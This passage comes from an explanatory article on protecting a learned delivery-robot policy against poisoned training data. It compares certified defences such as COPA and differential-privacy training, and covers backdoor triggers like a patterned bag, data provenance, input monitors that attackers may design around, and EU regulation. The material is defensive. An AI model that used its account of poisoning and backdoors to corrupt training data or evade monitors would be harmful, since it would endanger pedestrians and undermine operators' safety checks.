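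To find that lowest score, a program lists every action an attacker could force at each step and follows every resulting path. Two possible actions at each of 20 steps already produce about a million paths. The search also requires discrete actions and an environment without randomness, so it doesn't suit a crowded pavement.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the search with *differential privacy*, a technique developed to hide whether a particular person's data is in a training set. At every step, the training program limits how far any one recording can move the model, then adds random noise. For datasets that differ in r recordings, the probability of any training outcome can then differ by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small constant δ. More poisoned recordings raise ε, and more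 noise lowers it. If the total reward always lies between 0 and b, and J is its average, then

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε) × (J(clean) − bδ)

If we ignore δ, the policy is certain to keep at least half its average reward as long as ε is at most ln 2 (about 0.69). This guarantee holds for random environments and continuous actions. For single actions in games with a few possible moves, Liu and colleagues train 50 policies and compare how many choose each move.

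They tested the method on recordings of two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout. It guaranteed a loss of no more than half the reward with 7.17% of the recordings poisoned in Freeway and 2.05% in Breakout. For COPA, they report 0.008% and 0.0075%.

This comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. The Freeway dataset had 976 recordings, so 7.17% is about 70 recordings, but 0.008% would be less than a tenth of one. The older figure must therefore come from a larger dataset, where the same number of poisoned recordings is a smaller percentage. COPA's search was also so slow that its reward guarantees covered only the first 400 of 2,000 steps in Freeway and the first 75 of 600 in Breakout.

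The certificates for single actions allow a fairer comparison. The table gives results for one learning algorithm, DQN. The last column shows how many recordings can be poisoned without changing an action, averaged over the game.

| Game | Training | Average score | Poisoned recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Ordinary | 20.1 | No guarantee |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway | Medium noise | 16.6 | 58.7 |
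| Freeway | Strong noise | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout | Ordinary | 385.4 | No guarantee |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | Medium noise | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | Strong noise | 268.4 | 16.9 |

At similar scores, the medium-noise method tolerated almost six times as many poisoned recordings as COPA in Freeway, but only 15% more in Breakout. Both methods lowered the score by about a sixth compared with ordinary training. The drop can be much larger with another algorithm, as when strong noise reduced C51's Breakout score from 389 to 103.

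A delivery robot would also need a much stronger guarantee than keeping half its reward. To limit the loss to 2%, ε would have to stay below about 0.02, which would require far fewer poisoned recordings or far more noise. The guarantee applies to the average reward over many noisy training runs, so a single deployed policy could do worse.

Some tasks are harder to attack than others, whatever the defence. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) analyses a simplified, linear type of decision problem and derives a test for whether an attacker can force a chosen policy by changing rewards, with total tampering that grows more slowly than the amount of training. On linear approximations of more realistic environments, the test accurately predicted which attacks would succeed. Because these are approximations, the test can predict but not prove whether an attack would succeed in the original environments.

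### What certificates leave out

A certificate guarantees that an answer stays the same, even if the answer is wrong. The delivery log's timestamp error affects every part of the training data. If the company trained 100 models on that log, nearly all of them would learn to brake late, and their almost unanimous vote would produce a very strong certificate. Levine and Feizi therefore report how many test images are both certified and correctly classified.

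The guarantee also covers only the data that the company divided into parts. If all 100 models start from the same pretrained vision model, poison in that model's training data can change every vote. The label-only methods have a similar gap, because they assume the images are uncorrupted. A certificate for training data also doesn't limit the effect of mud on the lens, which can change all 100 votes.

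These guarantees depend on the assumed budget. Wu and colleagues warn users not to rely on COPA's guarantee if an attacker can change many recordings or the training program itself. Meyer and colleagues add that a certificate based on the wrong assumptions about label errors can make an unreliable prediction look trustworthy.

For a robot, each certified action also covers only one exact situation. The company might prove that the command stays "stop" for 1,000 recorded images of a kerb. Poisoned data could still change an earlier command, and the robot might then reach the kerb at an angle none of those images show.

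## Using the results to decide on deployment

The delivery company knows from its tests roughly how much bad data could reduce the robot's performance. Whether that reduction is acceptable depends on what happens on the pavement when the robot fails.

### Setting a tolerance from the harm

To set its tolerance, the company can work backwards from the harm it wants to prevent:

contacts per year = N × m × h

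Here N is the number of times a year the robots need to stop for a person, m is the share of those stops they miss, and h is the share of missed stops in which a robot touches the person.

Suppose each of the twenty robots needs to stop for someone 50 times a day, so N is 365,000 a year, and that only 2% of missed stops end in contact because most people step aside. If the robots stop 95 times in 100, the company's minimum, they would miss 18,250 stops a year and touch someone 365 times, or once a day. That minimum was good enough for comparing learning methods, but it is far too low for a robot with no other protection.

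If the company accepts one contact a year, m can be at most 0.014%. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 22,000 staged crossings without a missed stop, which isn't practical. Reducing h is easier. A simple distance sensor that triggers the brakes directly, with no learned model in between, might prevent 99% of the contacts that would otherwise follow a missed stop. The policy could then miss up to 1.4% of its stops, and about 220 crossings without a miss would be enough evidence.

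The calculation assumes that the extra brake works just as well when the policy has failed. A corrupted log can't affect a sensor that isn't trained on data, but mud could cover the sensor and the camera at the same time, so the company should test them together. The 1.4% limit also has to hold under every corruption the company considers credible, not only after clean training.

### Choosing between two methods

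Suppose two learning methods both meet this safety limit, but their robots differ in how often they complete a trip without staff having to rescue them.

| Method | Trips completed after clean training | Trips completed after corrupted training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% |
| B | 85% | 75% |

If q is the probability that the training data is corrupted, the expected completion rates in percent are

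A: 95(1 − q) + 40q = 95 − 55q

B: 85(1 − q) + 75q = 85 − 10q

The expected completion rates are equal when 45q = 10, so B's is higher once q exceeds about 22%. At q = 5%, A completes about 92% of trips and B about 85%. At q = 40%, A completes 73% and B 81%.

This treats every failed trip as equally bad. In practice, staff may be able to rescue 5 robots in every 100 trips but not 60, and any they couldn't rescue would block the pavement for hours. If each failure after corrupted training is three times as bad as an ordinary one, B becomes the better choice once q exceeds 9%.

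The threshold also depends on how precisely the company has measured the four rates. If each rate comes from 100 trips, the ten-point gap after clean training could plausibly be from 2 to 18 points, and that uncertainty alone would put the threshold anywhere from 5% to 34%. With 1,000 trips per rate, the threshold's range narrows to 17% to 26%.

For accidents, the company can estimate q by auditing its own data. If it finds serious faults in three of 20 monthly logs, the estimate is 15%, which favours A. But with so few logs, the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 36%, so the audit doesn't settle the choice.

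### Why an attacker changes the calculation

No audit can determine q for an attack, because that probability depends on which method the company picks. Poisoning lowers A's completion rate by 55 points but B's by only 10. A saboteur who thinks an attack is worth the effort only if it ruins at least 20 trips in 100 would attack A and leave B alone. The company would then complete 40% of its trips if it picked A and 85% if it picked B. If it had used B for years without an attack, that record would make A seem safer than it is.

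Keeping the choice secret wouldn't solve the problem. An attacker who loses nothing by poisoning the data can do so whichever method the company uses, and B then completes 75% of trips. Switching between the methods at random can't guarantee more than 75%, since every trip with A would lower the average when the data is poisoned.

The company may therefore prefer to set a minimum acceptable score. If keeping its contracts requires completing 70% of trips under every credible corruption, A fails and B passes, whatever q is. If it requires 80%, both fail, and the company has to find a third method or make the corruption less likely. It should choose the minimum before seeing the results, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick one that its favourite method can reach.

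A minimum score doesn't account for how unlikely a corruption is, so a single far-fetched test could rule out the better method. For example, no method would pass a test on a log with every label reversed. Every attack on the list therefore needs a budget that someone could realistically have, and a certificate can replace a measured score only if it covers that budget. A sensible compromise is to reject any method that falls below the minimum, then choose the remaining method with the highest expected rate, using the probability of an accident as q.

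### Limiting where the robot may operate

A policy that fails a test under one condition may still be useful where that condition doesn't arise. To find those places, the tester can use a fuller version of Awadid and Robert's procedure, reducing the disturbance almost to zero, even after the policy has passed, and recording the loss at each level. The results might show that the delivery robot stops reliably in daylight with up to a tenth of its lens covered in mud, but can't tolerate any mud after dusk. The company could then run it only in daylight and call it back for cleaning when mud covers a twentieth of the lens.

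Operating limits also reduce the harm directly. Avoiding the busiest crossings lowers N, and driving more slowly probably lowers h. A robot that brakes half a second late goes 25 centimetres too far at half a metre per second and 50 centimetres too far at one metre per second.

The robot has to enforce each limit without relying on the policy. It can use a clock to stay indoors after dusk and a map to avoid a particular crossing.

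These limits provide little protection against a backdoor. Anyone can carry the patterned bag past the camera on a public pavement, so the company has to keep the poisoned data out of training.

### Recording where the data came from

For each recording, the company should note the robot, its software version, its sensor calibration and who supplied and labelled the data. It can also store a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the file since the company received it. A file that was already wrong when it arrived, such as a recording poisoned by the supplier, would still pass this check.

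These records are most useful when something goes wrong, because the company can leave out one source at a time and retrain. *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, by Brink, van Stijn and colleagues, describes a defence called *causal unlearning*, which removes different sets of training examples and checks whether the model still makes the same mistake. The company can't try every possible set among 800,000 records, but with four annotators and one supplier it has only five obvious ones to test.

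Brink and colleagues also describe collecting training data from different sources at different times, which makes it harder for an attacker to poison a large part of it. However, using more suppliers makes it more likely that at least one will plant a backdoor that needs only a few recordings. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of being dishonest. If the company buys everything from one supplier, there is a 2% chance that all the purchased recordings are suspect. If it buys a tenth of the recordings from each of ten suppliers, the chance that at least one is dishonest rises to 18%.

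An opinion piece from the U.S. Naval Institute recommends buying data only from trusted vendors or collecting it yourself, not sharing datasets between projects, and hiding how you collect data. The first suggestion suits a company that can record its own drivers. Separate datasets would stop one bad file from affecting every product, but the delivery company has only 160 training stops for cyclists, too few to divide. Secrecy might hinder an outsider but not an annotator, who already knows how the process works.

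### Monitoring inputs and choosing a fallback

While the robot is driving, a separate program can check its inputs. A distance reading that stays at exactly 3 metres while the wheels are turning may mean that a sensor is stuck. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe two more general approaches. One estimates how uncertain each prediction is, so the system can ignore the unreliable ones. The other, *out-of-distribution detection*, identifies inputs that differ greatly from the training data.

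Brink and colleagues describe *feature squeezing* for images, which reduces the number of colours, smooths out small differences between pixels, and compares the model's outputs for the original and simplified images. If the command changes from "continue" to "stop", the original command depended on fine detail, possibly an attacker's faint pattern. They add that simplifying an image can also remove information the model needs, so the company has to check that it doesn't hide a distant pedestrian.

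Even a good monitor can raise too many alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of decisions would raise 36 false alarms an hour on a robot that makes ten decisions a second. Across the fleet of twenty, that is 720 an hour, or one every five seconds. Requiring five flags in a row would remove most isolated false alarms, but it takes half a second, and the robot can travel up to half a metre in that time. The rule would also remove fewer false alarms than expected if they come in runs, which is likely because consecutive images are so similar.

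Input monitoring wouldn't reveal that the policy had learned from the shifted timestamps to brake late, because the camera images are normal. It might also miss the patterned bag, which looks like an ordinary object. NIST's definition of white-box attacks includes those designed around a system's known defences, so the company should also test its monitor with attacks designed to evade it.

The robot then needs a safe response to an alarm. Stopping is usually safe on a pavement but can be dangerous in the middle of a road. A robot that hasn't left the kerb could stop, while one already on the road could finish crossing slowly, with the simple distance sensor still able to trigger the brakes. The company should test this fallback under the same faults that trigger it, because a fallback that steers by camera won't work if mud on the camera caused the alarm.

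The EU's Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026) sets rules for supervising *autonomous mobile machinery*, which it defines as mobile machinery that can perform its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. A pavement delivery robot seems to fit this definition. Where relevant, the machine must allow a remote supervisor to see its movement and surroundings, and to stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must also alert the supervisor to dangerous situations, and it must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

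The regulation also requires the robot to perform its safety functions by itself, even while it follows a remote order. A supervisor who mistakenly orders it to start should therefore not be able to override the brake. One person could hardly do this job with 720 false alarms an hour, so the company has to reduce that number before it relies on remote supervision.

### Retesting after each retraining

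Retraining creates a new policy, which may lose abilities the old one had or learn from newly corrupted data. The company should therefore repeat the safety tests before every release, and also after changing a sensor, updating the software or learning of a new attack. NIST warns that many defences are used because they seem to work, without proof that they are secure, so a new attack may defeat them.

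Frequent retraining also gives unsafe policies more chances to pass the tests. Suppose 5% of retrained policies are unsafe and the tests catch 80% of those. Each retraining then has a 1% chance of releasing an unsafe policy. A company that retrains twice a month has a 21% chance of releasing at least one in a given year, compared with 4% if it retrains every three months. Retraining less often is therefore safer, unless the new policy fixes a known fault.

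Retrying after a failed test carries a similar risk. If an unsafe policy has a 10% chance of passing and an engineer trains five such policies with different seeds, the chance that at least one will pass is 41%. The company should record every attempt and use new crossings for the final test. It can then release the policy to one robot first and keep the old version ready on the others.

### What laws and standards ask for

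According to the European Commission's page, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, and requires the instructions for use to state its accuracy and how the developer measured it. The article doesn't set a minimum score. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve robustness. Where appropriate, the measures against poisoning must also cover pretrained components.

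Under the article, the Commission should encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but for now developers have to choose their own numbers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

An amending law of 8 July 2026, also on EUR-Lex, postponed the high-risk rules and changed how they apply to machinery. The table shows the current dates, and the Machinery Regulation's start date comes from IBF Solutions.

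| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15, for high-risk AI in most of the other products it still covers directly |
| By 2 August 2028 | Equivalent new requirements for high-risk AI in machinery |

If the delivery robot counts as machinery, Article 15 will not apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the AI Act. These will cover high-risk AI that is a safety component or is itself the machine. The amended definition of a safety component includes any component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A policy that stops for pedestrians seems to meet this definition, although that alone does not make the policy high-risk.

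Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that this leaves workers without clear protection for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake never engages, and there is no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

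The amending law gives overlap between the two regulations as the reason for the change, and requires a consistent level of protection. The wait until August 2028 also applies to other regulated products, whose high-risk rules start on the same day. But makers of those products can already read the requirements, while machinery makers have to wait for the Commission to write theirs.

The Machinery Regulation also requires adequate protection against "accidental or intentional corruption", according to Compliance & Risks' *New EU Machinery Regulation Faces Implications of Emerging Technologies and Digital Transformation*. RISE's *The regulation of machinery products increases focus on cybersecurity* adds that a machine must be able to identify its installed software and record any interference with it, whether legitimate or not. It is less clear whether these rules would cover a mistake an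 annotator made months before the policy was deployed on the robot.

The amended law also has a grace period for AI systems that remain directly under the AI Act. If a company lawfully sells at least one unit before the high-risk rules start, it can keep selling the same model without meeting those rules until it significantly changes the design. A retrained policy might count as such a change, so a company that retrains often shouldn't rely on the grace period.

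Companies that follow *harmonised standards*, which the EU publishes in its Official Journal, are legally presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first of these standards, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. The others were still in development, so companies can't yet follow a harmonised standard for testing robustness.

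NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks is voluntary guidance. It works well as a checklist when a company describes its attackers, but it doesn't determine how much loss is acceptable.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Awadid and Robert cite its first part for a definition of robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its performance under any circumstances. That definition is too broad to test, so a company that adopts it still needs its own list of corruptions and limits. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI safety in road vehicles. UL 4600 covers the safety of autonomous products more generally, so it is the closer match for a pavement robot.

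### Do laboratory results hold on the street?

Many models perform well in development and poorly in use, a problem that Ben Braiek and Khomh call *train-serving skew*. They attribute it largely to the limits of training data, since real conditions are almost endless. Robustness tests have a similar weakness because they cover only the corruptions the tester thought of. The employees who walk in front of the robot at staged crossings may also behave more predictably than a child chasing a ball.

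There is particularly little evidence about attacks. Brink and colleagues note that the public knows little about which attacks take place, and they haven't checked in practice whether the defences they review work. The U.S. Naval Institute piece describes data poisoning as a real problem, but its main examples involve altered inputs to finished models, not poisoned training data. In one, Google's software mistook a turtle for a rifle, and in another, researchers made a Tesla drive towards oncoming traffic. Awadid and Robert report that companies have tried their testing procedure on tasks such as inspecting welds, but the detailed results are confidential.

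Defenders of laboratory tests can reply that a test doesn't have to predict performance on the street exactly. Ben Braiek and Khomh argue that artificial distortions can stand in for unforeseen changes and help to compare models. Even if methods A and B both complete fewer trips in the city than in the tests, B could still be the better choice when the data is corrupted. This argument is weaker when the test uses someone else's data, since the ranking of the virtual sensors changed from one dataset to the next.

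Results from tests that imitate a physical cause should carry over to deployment better than results from tests that add arbitrary noise. One of the tools that Awadid and Robert describe matches image faults to their causes, for example blur to a vibrating camera or missing lines to a broken sensor.

A failure in the laboratory is often more informative than a pass. If a half-second timestamp error makes the robot brake late in the test, the same error in a real log would very likely do so too. A pass shows only that the robot coped with the versions of the fault that the company tried. A failure is less informative when the test gives the attacker unrealistic power, such as direct control of every pixel.

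The company can also measure how well its test results match performance in real use. Suppose its tests predict that the robot will stop 97% of the time with a slightly muddy lens. During a trial, an employee walks beside each robot, ready to brake. The robots need to stop 300 times with mud on the lens and do so 279 times, or 93%. The plausible range for the true rate is 90 to 95%, so the prediction was too high, and the company should have the lenses cleaned more often.

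This works only for faults that happen often. Poisoning attacks are too rare for the company to wait for 300 of them, and a year without an incident reveals little about a backdoor that nobody has triggered. The company can relax its limits for mud and darkness as it gains experience on the street, but it should keep its rules on where the data comes from.
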